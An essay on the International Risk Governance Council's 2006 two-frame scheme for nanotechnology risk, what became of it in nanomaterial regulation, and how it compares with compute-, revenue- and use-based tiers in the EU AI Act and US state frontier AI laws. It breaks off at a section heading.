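# The IRGC's two frames for nanotechnology risk as a precedent for AI tiers

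## The 2006 white paper and its two frames

An AI tier is a category of AI model, developer or use with its own set of duties. Some legislators define tiers by the computing power used to train a model, and some AI developers define them by what a model can do. Both must decide which systems need stricter handling before most of those systems exist. Nanotechnology raised much the same difficulty twenty years ago. Ortwin Renn, a German sociologist of risk, and Mihail (Mike) Roco, an engineer at the US National Science Foundation, addressed it in a 2006 white paper, *Nanotechnology Risk Governance*, by dividing the field's products into two groups called frames. They were writing about materials and devices, so any lesson for AI tiers is an inference from their scheme.

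### The technology and the authors

Nanotechnology is the making and use of structures between about 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) in size. Familiar substances behave differently in that range. A very small particle has a large surface for its volume, so a larger share of its atoms are at the surface, loosely bonded and ready to react. Strength, colour, magnetism and conductivity can all change while the chemical composition stays the same. *Nanotechnology Risk Governance*, a later book chapter by Roco and Renn that shares the white paper's title, puts the strongest changes below roughly 10 to 20 nanometres, where quantum effects begin to dominate.

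Nanomaterials raise concern because of the same properties that make them useful. A material that is harmless as a coarse powder may inflame tissue as a fine one, and toxicologists had already found that some nanosized particles travel along nerve fibres into the brain. The safety record of a bulk substance is therefore limited evidence that its nanoscale form is safe.

The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), which published the white paper, is an independent foundation in Switzerland that advises governments and companies on emerging risks but has no power to make rules. It took up nanotechnology in 2005, with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency, the US State Department, the Swiss development agency and the reinsurer Swiss Re. Renn and Roco led the project together. Renn had just written the council's general framework for handling risk. Roco was the National Science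 Foundation's senior adviser on nanotechnology and a principal architect of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the US government's research programme. He was therefore sorting the risks of a technology he was also one of the chief promoters of, which is relevant when judging his forecasts.

The white paper appeared in June 2006. In July, Swiss Re hosted a conference near Zurich where companies, officials, researchers and campaigners from more than 30 countries examined it in detail. Swiss Re's *The Risk Governance of Nanotechnology* (2006) records their responses. IRGC then published a shorter policy brief for officials, also titled *Nanotechnology Risk Governance* (2007), with plainer definitions.

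### Four generations, two frames

The frames are based on a sequence Roco had worked out for the whole field, from simple particles to machines made of molecules. The dates mark when he expected the first industrial prototypes and commercial products, so the lower half of the table was still a forecast in 2006.

| Generation | Expected from | Behaviour in use | Examples | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
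| Passive nanostructures | about 2000 | Structure and function stay steady | Coatings, particles in cosmetics, reinforced plastics | 1 |
| Active nanostructures | about 2005 | State changes during operation | Targeted drugs, sensors, actuators, 3D transistors | 2 |
| Integrated nanosystems | about 2010 | Many parts interact, and new behaviour may emerge from the whole | Artificial organs, nanoscale networks | 2 |
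| Molecular nanosystems | 2015 to 2020 | Single molecules act as devices, in the manner of living systems | Nanoscale gene therapies, self-assembling molecules | 2 |

Frame 1 covers the first generation of nanotechnology products, and Frame 2 covers all later generations. In the policy brief, IRGC said that regulators could mostly handle Frame 1 products with existing laws and procedures, since these products behave stably and do not confront society with "excessive novelty". It said that many Frame 2 products would probably fall outside any existing regulator's remit, and that the methods for assessing them might not exist.

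Frame 1 covered familiar kinds of risk, which toxicologists knew how to study even where they had not yet done so, but it was not the safe tier. One inventory of the time listed over 500 consumer products that claimed to contain nanostructures, from sports gear to food supplements, and nobody understood their toxicity well. Roco and Renn wrote that companies were bringing Frame 1 products to market faster than risk assessors could appraise them.

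The stated reason for splitting the field into two frames is that if everything from a paint additive to a brain implant is called "nanotechnology", alarm about the implant will spread to the paint, although the two need quite different handling. Renn and Roco thought a single serious accident could discredit the whole field in this way. In the policy brief, IRGC went further and asked communicators to make sure that worries about Frame 2 did not unnecessarily raise "anxiety regarding Frame One products".

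That aim is reasonable, but it also suited anyone selling Frame 1 products in 2006. If ethics and social consequences belong mainly to Frame 2, they apply mainly to products that nobody has made yet, and the sunscreens and food additives already on the shelf get a toxicology test and little else. Swiss Re reported that participants at the Zurich conference felt strongly about this. One suggestion was a "Frame Zero", in which society would first decide whether it wanted nanotechnology in any form. Most participants still found the two frames useful for analysis, though hard to explain to the public, and only a few rejected them outright.

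### Sorting the risks

Beneath the frames lies a finer classification, which Renn and Roco took over from the council's general framework. It groups risks by what makes them hard to judge. With a simple risk, cause and effect are plain. Complexity means that the causes are tangled, so that experts have to work to trace them. Uncertainty means low confidence in cause and effect even after the experts have done that work. Ambiguity means that people disagree over what the evidence means or which values apply, and more data may not help. Each calls for its own methods and its own people in the room, as Roco and Renn set out:

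| Kind of risk | Nanotechnology case | Main instruments | Participants | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Naturally nanostructured materials | Statistical risk analysis | Agency staff, stakeholders | 1 |
| Complex | Engineered passive nanostructures | Probabilistic risk modelling | Agency staff, outside experts, stakeholders | 1 |
| Uncertain | Active nanostructures | Modelling, plus a judgement of how much caution is enough | The same, including industry and directly affected groups | 2 |
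| Ambiguous | Large and molecular nanosystems | All of these, plus trade-off analysis and public deliberation | The same, plus the general public | 2 |

Frame 1 requires tests for toxicity to people and ecosystems, and a decision on what to measure, because surface area may matter as much as weight. Employers should monitor exposure and protect workers. Products should be tested before sale and assessed over their whole life, including disposal. Since hardly any laws dealt specifically with nanotechnology, Renn and Roco proposed international voluntary codes until formal rules were ready. IRGC estimated that industry could adopt such codes within a few years, whereas regulation would take about ten. In the same brief, it conceded that voluntary schemes tend to settle on the weakest standard all participants will accept, and do little about firms that don't join.

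Frame 2 includes everything in Frame 1 and adds to it. Assessors should use scenarios to identify hazards that no one can yet test for, and estimate exposure by following possible chains of causes. The tools for uncertain risks now include containment, which means limiting where a material can go and keeping it retrievable. Governments should build the capacity to cope with surprises, review their institutions periodically, and hold a public debate on whether particular applications are welcome. IRGC summed up the difference by saying that Frame 1 calls for robustness, which means reducing the hazards one can find, while Frame 2 also calls for resilience, which means being able to absorb the hazards nobody found.

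Most of the Frame 1 duties, such as testing, labelling and proper disposal, apply to a product. Frame 2, the upper tier, adds duties that apply largely to institutions, so a good part of the extra burden falls on governments. A manufacturer can comply with a requirement for toxicity data, but it is much less clear how it would comply with "periodic review of national and international institutional frameworks", or how anyone would know that a product had passed.

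Renn and Roco assigned the sorting of items to a screening board made up of the people who assess risks and public concerns, the managers who must act on the results, and stakeholders such as industry, campaign groups and related agencies. The board sorts items before the full assessment starts, and it can send one item down several routes at once. When its members cannot agree, they fall back on a worst-case analysis that considers whether monitoring would catch harm early and whether anyone could reverse it. In its policy brief, IRGC offered a softer alternative, which was to look for the dominant category instead of the single correct one and to revisit the choice later.

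The design includes revisiting how items are classified, so a Frame 2 item may move to Frame 1 methods once researchers understand it better. Moves from Frame 1 to Frame 2 got less thought, and participants in Zurich asked for someone to watch Frame 1 products for new uncertainties that would change their status. These moves seem more important for safety, since a product moved to Frame 2 late has already been on sale.

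### What Frame 2 is about

Readers often reduce the scheme to a contrast in time, with Frame 1 for today's products and Frame 2, the "anticipatory" frame, for tomorrow's. *Nanotechnology risks & benefits, near- and long-term, debated at IRGC*, a post by the Foresight Institute, a think tank with a long interest in molecular machines, explained the frames this way after the Zurich meeting. Anticipatory governance means preparing rules and institutions before a technology's products and effects are known, and on this reading Frame 2 is an early case of it.

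The white paper does not quite support that. Renn and Roco define Frame 2 as a debate about the social desirability of innovations, and add that it is not directed at anticipating unknown impacts. IRGC (2008) kept "social desirability of innovations" as the definition in its slides, and listed under it the pace of modernisation, the changing boundary between people and machines, and the ethics of intervening in the body and the environment.

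Anticipating a technology's effects is different from deciding whether it should be sold. Suppose a company builds a chip that regulates a healthy person's mood, and it works exactly as designed, with no side effects. Nothing is left to anticipate, but whether anyone should sell it is still an open question. Roco and Renn give brain modification as an example of this sort of case. They used a chart that sorts risks by probability and size of consequence into acceptable, tolerable and intolerable. They classed most natural nanomaterials as acceptable and explosive materials designed for some other purpose as intolerable. They set brain modification apart as "not defined", because the chart has no axis for whether people want it. This is why concern assessment, the study of how people perceive a risk and what social effects they fear, takes priority in Frame 2, while scientific risk assessment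 takes priority in Frame 1.

Elsewhere in the white paper, however, Renn and Roco do ask for anticipatory regulation. In later documents, IRGC called for "anticipatory and coordinated measures" against applications that could do irreversible and significant damage, without limiting the call to either frame, and Roco and Renn listed "anticipatory and integrative measures" among the features of Frame 2. These passages are in some tension. Probably the kindest reading is that desirability defines Frame 2, and anticipation is one of the tools that people working within it will need because they must make decisions before most of the products exist. A summary that mentions only anticipation omits desirability, the most unusual part of the scheme.

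The boundary between the frames is similarly unclear. Renn and Roco insisted that the two debates "should not be mixed", because of the contagion already described, but also allowed that they "shade into each other". Both claims may be true, but a screening board can act on only one of them at a time. At the conference, Roco placed the transition at the start of the second generation, where structures begin to change state during use, and Swiss Re noted that how to deal with it "needs further consideration". Participants would have liked a continuum of complexity, or at least a transition period. Some had the more basic complaint that everything in Frame 2 could be said about any new technology.

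### Three products in the scheme

A mineral particle in sunscreen is a passive nanostructure and belongs in Frame 1, because it sits on the skin and blocks ultraviolet light in the same way all day. It raises familiar open questions about whether it gets through skin or into the lungs of workers who handle the powder, and what happens when it washes off into a lake. Roco and Renn named cosmetics and food as the main first-generation worry because production is large and exposure high. Toxicologists can answer most of these questions with time and money, and the remaining argument is over how much precaution to take in the meantime.

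A targeted cancer drug, unlike the sunscreen, belongs in Frame 2. Its particle has several components and changes its structure when it reaches the tumour, which makes it an active nanostructure. All the sunscreen tests still apply, but assessors would also want scenarios for what happens if the change occurs in the wrong organ or stops partway. The drug brings the uncertainty of Frame 2 with very little of the ambiguity, because few people consider a better cancer treatment socially undesirable. It also falls within the remit of medicines regulators, who already require trials before anyone can sell a drug.

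Roco and Renn listed "3-D transistors", switches built upwards from the surface of a chip instead of flat on it, among the active nanostructures, along with amplifiers and actuators. This follows the rule, since a transistor works by changing state, billions of times a second. The transistor therefore goes into Frame 2, which is for cases where knowledge is thin and values are contested, while the particle that people put on their children's skin goes into Frame 1. Yet nobody is going to convene a citizens' panel about the transistor, which is sealed inside a package and whose switching engineers can predict very well.

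The boundary depends on how a product behaves, not on how much harm it might do. Participants in Zurich came close to saying so when they pointed out that second-generation products can be complex and active without being evolving or unstable. The definition of Frame 2 combines changing behaviour, poor knowledge and disputed desirability. All three held for a self-assembling molecular machine in 2006, but only the first holds for the transistor, and perhaps the first two for the drug. Reclassification only partly fixes this. Better knowledge can move an item to Frame 1 methods, but a transistor will go on switching however well engineers understand it, so by the letter of the definition it never leaves Frame 2. A sensible screening board would presumably treat the transistor as a simple risk, but it would be relying on its own judgement rather than on the frames.

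Any system of tiers has to settle what puts an item in a tier, who decides and whether the item can move, and what duties follow. The white paper sorts items by how they behave during use, which serves as a proxy, though sometimes a poor one, for the state of knowledge and the degree of social dispute. A mixed screening board assigns the frame and can revise its decision when knowledge changes, but no fixed trigger requires a review. The duties in Frame 1 are testing and voluntary codes, and Frame 2 adds scenarios, containment, institutional review and public debate. IRGC could only make recommendations, so governments were free to decide whether to set up a screening board, and companies whether to run tests.

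## What happened in nanotechnology after 2006

The white paper forecast that Frame 2 products would soon follow the simple ones and proposed handling them separately. In the twenty years since, some second-generation products have arrived, mostly later than Roco predicted. They have not been handled separately, and no law appears to have adopted the two frames.

### Counting active nanostructures

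Roco dated the second generation to 2005, as he had in the news feature *Nanotechnology* (2004). James Tour, a chemist at Rice University, expected a much longer wait. In 2007 he estimated that active nanotechnologies would take 15 to 50 years to reach the market, and hybrids of passive and active 7 to 12. J. Clarence Davies compared the two forecasts in *Oversight of Next Generation Nanotechnology* (2009) and thought Roco might be too optimistic.

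Part of the gap comes from different definitions of "active". Tour reserved the word for cases where "the nano entity does something elaborate", and his example was the nanocar, a single molecule built to carry atoms across a surface. Roco counted transistors as active, which makes a forecast much easier to fulfil.

Several researchers counted papers to find out whether a shift to active nanostructures was under way. Subramanian (2009), in *Active Nanotechnology*, started from the definition in a US National Science Foundation grant programme and searched for papers that paired a material term, such as "nano" or "quantum dot", with an activity term, such as "motor", "switch" or "sensor". The search covered 1995 to July 2008 and returned over 21,000 records. Very few keywords are unique to active nanostructures, so Subramanian had to read abstracts to decide what counted, and claimed only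 that the collection held many real examples and some false positives.

The journal version, *Is there a shift to "active nanostructures"?* (Subramanian, Youtie and colleagues, 2010), reported a sharp rise in publications on active nanostructures in 2006 that lasted into early 2008. The rise seems to fit the forecast almost on time, but some of it could be scientists adopting a funder's vocabulary. In 2006 the National Science Foundation, Roco's employer, also invited proposals for "Active Nanostructures and Nanosystems", a programme that gave $30 million to more than 50 projects.

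A larger search found no such jump. Suominen, Li and colleagues (2016), in *A bibliometric analysis of the development of next generation active nanotechnologies*, wanted a keyword search that others could repeat. They took candidate terms from Renn and Roco, interviewed Roco twice, and tested the terms on 757,868 nanotechnology records from 1990 to 2010. Most of the obvious words failed. Scientists rarely wrote "active nano", and "systems" and "dynamic" were far too general. The final list included "biosensor", "actuator" and the names of individual motor proteins.

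The later search found more than 46,000 active papers, or 6.1 percent of the total, compared with about 29,000, or 4.1 percent, in the earlier study. The active share rose from 3 percent in 1991 to 8 percent in 2010. Between 2006 and 2010, the number of active papers grew by 19 percent a year, and the number of all nanotechnology papers grew by 11 percent. Suominen and colleagues found steady growth with no sudden rise, so the jump in 2006 may have resulted from the earlier study's search method.

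Research did move in the direction Roco predicted, but much of it was about transistors. Nearly 40 percent of the active papers mentioned transistors, a third were about biosensors, and fewer than 1 percent mentioned nanorobots. Suominen and colleagues acknowledged that keywords could not distinguish a transistor made from a single molecule from a standard one with nanoscale parts, but they kept the term. Without the transistor papers, the active share over the whole period falls below 4 percent. Patents followed a similar pattern. About 4 percent of nanotechnology patent records from 1990 to 2012 were active, and over 40 percent of those concerned transistors.

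These difficulties count against the sorting rule as well as the forecast. Two studies, one of which consulted Roco by telephone, could not separate passive from active nanostructures without repeated judgement calls. A screening board would have an easier job because it would examine one product with a full file instead of thousands of abstracts. But it would still face the problem Subramanian raised, that IRGC's account of the frames treated the risks of active nanostructures as distinct without explaining the science in enough detail for an outsider to judge the claim.

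### What reached the market

In 2016 Suominen and colleagues described most nanotechnology applications up to then as incremental improvements to products such as chips, displays, car parts and coatings. The clearest second-generation success was in chips. Intel began selling processors with 3D transistors in 2012, and the design has since become standard in advanced chips.

Medical uses took longer. In 2018 US regulators approved patisiran, a drug that uses fatty nanoparticles to carry RNA into liver cells, and from late 2020 hundreds of millions of people received COVID-19 vaccines with a similar carrier. Some of the fats in these particles gain a positive charge in the acidic compartments of a cell, which helps to release the RNA. The particles therefore seem to meet the white paper's definition of active nanostructures. Medicines regulators assessed them as medicines, through clinical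 trials, and did not need a new category. The public argued a lot about the vaccines, but little of the dispute was about whether a particle changes state.

A generous scorer could give the forecasts more credit, because Roco had listed nanoscale gene therapies in the fourth generation and an RNA drug approved in 2018 is at least related to those. But neither the single-molecule devices that define that generation nor artificial organs built from nanosystems are ordinary commercial products even now. Davies noted that even experts struggled to tell the last three generations apart, which makes the later forecasts hard to score. This confusion matters less for the frames, because all three generations belong in Frame 2.

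The forecast was roughly right about the second generation, though optimistic about timing, and too early about later generations. This makes it harder to persuade governments to adopt the sorting rule, since few ministers will take political risks to build institutions for products that keep failing to appear. It doesn't refute the rule, because a rule for handling self-assembling machines could be sound even if none exist.

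### From voluntary reporting to binding rules

For Frame 1, events followed the IRGC's plan fairly closely, with voluntary codes coming first and formal rules later. The voluntary schemes were as weak as the IRGC had feared.

The British government ran a voluntary reporting scheme from 2006 to 2008 and received about a dozen submissions. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opened its Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program in January 2008. By that December, 29 companies and trade associations had submitted information on 123 materials, but only four companies had agreed to join the part of the programme that would develop new data. In *Settling into the midstream?* (2016), a review of a decade of writing on nanotechnology governance, Bosso considered the American programme a failure because it produced so little information.

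Companies risked little by staying out of the voluntary scheme. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, Davies explained, the EPA had to show that a substance posed an "unreasonable risk" before it could demand the data needed to determine whether the risk existed. The agency also treated a nanomaterial as a new substance only if its molecular structure was new, so most nanomaterials, including nanoscale silver, did not count. About 30 did, and the agency required safety data for only one. Bosso argued that voluntary schemes need a threat of regulation behind them.

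In 2016 Congress amended the 1976 Toxic Substances Control Act, requiring safety reviews of chemicals already on the market and narrowing companies' right to keep data secret. In 2017 the EPA issued a reporting rule for nanoscale materials. Manufacturers and processors must report once on what they already know about a material's identity, production, uses, exposure and hazards, but they don't have to run new tests.

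The European Union went further. Since January 2020, companies registering a substance under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, have had to describe each nanoscale form, including its particle size, shape and surface treatment, and supply safety information specific to it. In 2009, Davies had criticised REACH for basing many of its duties on the weight produced, a poor measure for materials that matter in tiny amounts. REACH still requires registration only from one tonne a year.

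The American rule came eleven years after the white paper, and the European one nearly fourteen. IRGC's guess of about ten years was rather more accurate than Roco's dates for the later generations of products.

### Frame 2 without a law

Both rules cover materials made of particles with at least one dimension between 1 and 100 nanometres, and the American rule also requires that the small size give the material new properties. Neither definition depends on whether the material changes during use. Suominen and colleagues had likewise noted in 2016 that existing regulatory definitions described the particle and included little about what it did. The European Chemicals Agency commissioned a study of the market for "next generation" nanomaterials, published in 2019, but EU chemicals law still has no separate tier for them.

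The omission could cause problems for regulators. Davies asked which form a regulator should assess if a material changes form after manufacture when exposed to light or acid, and what happens when registered substances assemble themselves into something unregistered. A rule that classifies materials by their size at manufacture does not readily resolve either question.

Safety research has a similar gap. According to *Towards safe and sustainable innovation in nanotechnology* (2021), a review of materials designed to respond to their surroundings, the European Commission had put more than €300 million into nanomaterial safety since 1999, but had not designed that work for materials that change over time. Methods developed for passive materials may partly apply to them, though the review called for a thorough assessment first. The focus on passive materials seems defensible, since those were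 the ones people were breathing in and rubbing on their skin. But it also meant that knowledge about Frame 2 grew more slowly than knowledge about Frame 1, and a Frame 2 product could move to simpler treatment only if that knowledge improved.

The other half of Frame 2, the debate over which products society wants, fared no better as law. A 2003 US statute already called for public input through citizens' panels and similar events, but Davies found that little effort had gone into this part. The National Science Foundation funded two centres on nanotechnology in society and a network of researchers, whom Bosso credited with improving the public discussion. The researchers could study and advise, but they had no power to block a product on the grounds that people did not want it. By 2016 most of the federal money for such work had ended.

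The white paper influenced scholars more than legislators, and that influence put no duties on anybody. Suominen and colleagues drew search terms from its categories, and the 2021 review repeated IRGC's warning about active nanostructures. *Framework for the Analysis of Nanotechnologies’ Impacts and Ethical Acceptability* (2014) started from the two frames and added a distinction between the sources of a product's impacts.

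### Davies's new department

Davies made the most ambitious attempt to prepare for later generations of nanotechnology. He was a political scientist who had helped plan the EPA in 1970 and had written the first version of what became the Toxic Substances Control Act. By 2009 he thought the American system was too weak for existing nanotechnology and hopeless for what would follow. He proposed a Department of Environmental and Consumer Protection, which would merge the EPA with five other federal bodies responsible for oceans and weather, geology, consumer products and workplace safety. It would have about 43,600 staff and a budget of roughly $18 billion, and would devote more of its resources to science than to enforcement.

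Davies wanted the department to regulate products instead of materials. Carbon nanotubes that might act like asbestos when loose may be harmless when locked inside plastic, so the material alone is a poor guide to the risk. Each manufacturer would write a "sustainability plan" setting out what was in a product, how people would use and discard it, and why it posed no undue risk. The government would then place the product in one of four categories:

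| Category | Products | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very unlikely to do harm, such as books and furniture (70 to 90 percent of all products) | The manufacturer keeps the plan on file, or needs none |
| 2 | Safe enough if users have the right information, such as some household cleaners | Safety data sheet or label |
| 3 | Category 1 or 2 products that come under suspicion after sale | Government review, with power to halt production or sales |
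| 4 | Some probability of harm, such as pesticides | Government review before sale |

This is also a tier system, and in some ways a better one than the two frames. It sorts products by expected harm, so a transistor sealed inside a chip would presumably fall into category 1 no matter how often it switched. Category 3 also provides a way to catch simple products that turn out to be less simple, which participants at the Zurich conference had asked for. The system's weakness is that estimating harm before sorting takes resources, and Davies conceded that the agency's resources would partly determine how many products went into each category. He suggested "social impact statements", modelled on environmental ones, for the wider social effects that the four categories leave out, but did not settle who would write them.

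Congress never created the department. Davies had offered it as the start of a discussion and expected change on this scale to take a decade or more. Bosso attributed the inaction to the main American environmental statutes, which date from 1969 to 1976, and to the court rulings, agency habits and entrenched interests that had built up around them over decades. An attempt to update the chemicals law collapsed after the 2010 election, and even a modest reform took until 2016. Bosso thought that anything more fundamental would require a crisis of public faith like the one Three Mile Island caused for nuclear power.

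Nanotechnology has fortunately had no such crisis, but without the accident Renn and Roco feared, there was very little pressure to build the institutions that Frame 2 called for. American politics also stopped Davies's quite different rule. The failure to build Frame 2's institutions is therefore weak evidence about whether the sorting rule was any good.

### One category or many

A more basic objection is that "nanotechnology" is the wrong thing to regulate. *The missing link in nanomaterials governance* (Rafols, van Zwanenberg and colleagues, 2009) reported that expert reviews kept reaching this conclusion, because the word covers a "palette of disparate technologies" that share little except their scale. One of its examples is a London chemist whose work on titanium dioxide crystals began with solar cells and branched into airport security sensors and light-emitting displays. The same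 oxide also goes into self-cleaning tiles, which pass from the tile maker to a builder to a household, where somebody eventually drills into them. Each use of the same material brings different exposures and different people who might object.

Renn and Roco arguably shared this complaint and meant the two frames to break the category up. That is an argument against a single nanotechnology law, but it only partly answers the complaint, because the frames divide products by behaviour and the complaint is largely about use. Solar cells, tiles and sunscreen can all contain passive titanium dioxide, so all three can sit in Frame 1, while the transistor and the brain implant are both in Frame 2.

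Bosso expected nanotechnology to disappear as a regulatory category on its own, because once products reach the market, a nanomaterial that kills microbes is regulated as a pesticide and one that carries medicine into the brain is regulated as a drug. This describes the RNA medicines well, but it was premature for chemicals, since the EPA issued its nanoscale reporting rule within a year and the EU's requirements followed. Regulators still use size as a reason to ask companies for information, while a product's intended use mostly determines how strict the approval will be.

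### Size, volume and use

Regulators answered the three questions about tiers quite differently from Renn and Roco. They apply the nanoscale rules to a material based on its particle size, sometimes also requiring that it have new properties, and they look at its intended use to decide whether stricter rules for drugs or pesticides also apply. They do not define tiers by how a material behaves during use, which was the white paper's test.

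Manufacturers measure their own materials and declare the results, which agencies can check or challenge. No screening board sorts the materials into tiers. A material can move to another tier, usually for routine reasons. Under REACH, the data requirements grow as production passes 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year, and a company that puts an existing material to a medical use must meet the rules for medicines. Authorities can also restrict a substance when evidence of harm emerges. However, no general rule moves a material to another tier because it has begun to behave in unexpected ways.

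Almost all the duties fall on companies, which must describe the material, report what they know about it and, in the EU, supply safety data. If the product is a medicine, they must complete full trials before selling it. This is recognisably the Frame 1 programme, but compulsory. Frame 2 would have required governments to review their own institutions and ask the public which products it wanted, but neither step became a condition for selling a product.

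## AI laws that set tiers by computing power, revenue or use

Legislators never gave nanotechnology a separate upper tier for products that change during use. They have created several upper tiers for AI since 2024, but there is no sign that they took the idea from the IRGC's white paper. Writers who compare the two technologies have mostly looked for broader lessons.

In December 2024 Microsoft began asking experts from eight fields what lessons their testing rules held for AI. Jennifer Dionne covered nanoscience, whose uses run from drug delivery to food packaging, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* concludes from nanoscience and genome editing that risk thresholds are hard to set in the abstract, and that risks are easier to assess once somebody applies the technology to a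 particular task. That conclusion is convenient for a company that sells general-purpose AI, because its customers would then share the testing. But Rafols and colleagues had already said much the same about titanium dioxide.

Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley drew a different lesson in a 2023 article for The Conversation. They argued that nanotechnology did well because its promoters consulted critics and outsiders early, whereas American politicians were consulting mainly AI executives and technical experts. Their account is more favourable than Davies's, in which little effort went into public input. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer 2024), from the American research institute RAND, covers nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, but not nanotechnology.

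Neither Microsoft's summary nor Maynard and Dudley's article mentions the two frames, so any match between the frames and AI law is an inference from the white paper and the laws.

### The EU's tiers for uses

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has two sets of tiers. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), it regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can do many tasks. A system is what somebody builds from a model and puts into use.

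For AI systems, the top tier is a list of banned practices. The list includes social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character in ways that lead to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment. Since 2 December 2026 it has also included generating non-consensual sexual content and child sexual abuse material, as the law firm Garrigues explained.

The next tier, "high-risk", covers listed uses such as hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, along with AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Within the listed uses, the Act exempts systems that perform narrow procedural tasks, unless they profile people. For example, software that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but software that only puts their CVs into a standard format may not be.

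Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and assess the system against the rules before selling it. They do this assessment themselves for most of the listed uses. Below this tier, providers must tell users that a chatbot is a machine and must mark synthetic content. They have few duties or none for much ordinary software, such as spam filters.

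The high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but the law firm Cooley reported that the EU postponed them through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring and credit, according to The National Law Review, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The marking duty was postponed much less, and generators already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to another law firm, Lewis Silkin (2026).

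These tiers are the closest AI law comes to the white paper. Renn and Roco preferred limiting particular applications to limiting a whole technology. The ban on sexual deepfakes does this by forbidding one use of image generators while leaving the generators legal. The ban on social scoring comes close to the question that defines Frame 2, because a scoring system could work exactly as designed and still be something Europeans do not want. But elected politicians answered that question without the citizens' debate that Renn and Roco had in mind.

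### The EU's tier for models

The second system applies to general-purpose models, regardless of how they are used. All their providers must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. They must also document the model and inform companies that build on it, unless the model is free and open-source. The Act adds an upper tier for models with "systemic risk", meaning models that are at least as capable as the most advanced ones and could cause harm across the EU. Free and open-source models in this tier are not exempt.

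Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act uses a compute threshold as a shortcut. It presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or multiplication. The cumulative count includes later fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data.

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can then argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The white paper included no similar procedure for removing the 3D transistor from Frame 2.

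The Commission can also put a model that falls below the threshold in the upper tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including test results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The provider can ask for a reassessment once six months have passed since the decision.

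The upper tier adds four main duties: providers must test the model, including with simulated attacks; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and secure the model against theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

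The compute tier is in force and enforceable, but the postponement means that the rules for high-risk uses, which are closer to what the white paper recommended, will not apply for another year or more.

### Three American states

American state laws set a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. That figure comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report on models above it. The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California adopted the 10^26 threshold but not the lower one for biological models.

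California's SB 53 sets tiers by computing power and revenue. Anyone who trains, or starts training, a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish a basic report when releasing the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer". It must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally.

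The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 set a threshold of $100 million in computing spending by a developer. Later amendments made revenue the test of size, which brought the act close to California's design. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in The Paypers, reported that the state had opened registration for large developers. Illinois followed with a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, identified it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers.

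| Law | Upper tier | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Presumed above 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Published framework, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | January 2026 |
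| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours, registration | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's, plus independent audits from 2028 | January 2027 |

The state laws mostly require developers to publish a plan and follow it, but let them decide what it contains. This resembles the voluntary codes of Frame 1, except that the laws carry penalties of up to $1 million for a violation in California and for a first violation in New York. Avoiding these laws would be harder for developers than avoiding the American nanomaterials programme was for chemical companies, but a weak plan may still satisfy the law.

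### One model, two lines

Developers can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) by the number of tokens (the fragments of words it learns from), and then by six. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it.

A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about

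6 × 200 billion × 15 trillion = 1.8 × 10^25 operations.

This is nearly twice the EU's line and less than a fifth of California's. The same model would have crossed the EU's line after about 8.3 trillion tokens, and would need about 83 trillion to cross California's. (In models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count in the formula.)

Suppose the developer then connects the finished model to a customer's email and payment systems and lets it run code. The model could already draft a refund policy, but now it can also issue refunds, so mistakes that a person would have caught in the text can become transactions. The training compute figure is still 1.8 × 10^25 because the model has had no further training.

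In California, the model stays below the threshold no matter how many permissions it receives. In the EU, it was already in the upper tier, where the provider must keep its risk assessment up to date. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model with the same permissions, because access to tools is among the grounds for designation, but someone there would first have to notice the model.

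The EU's use tiers respond more directly, because the system becomes high-risk if the customer uses the model to screen job applicants. Mills pointed out that a company that repurposes another's system this way takes on the provider's duties. Under guidelines the Commission issued in 2025, however, a company that modifies another's general-purpose model generally becomes the model's provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. That threshold would be 6 × 10^24 operations for this model, and connecting a payment system uses no training compute.

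### Why legislators count operations

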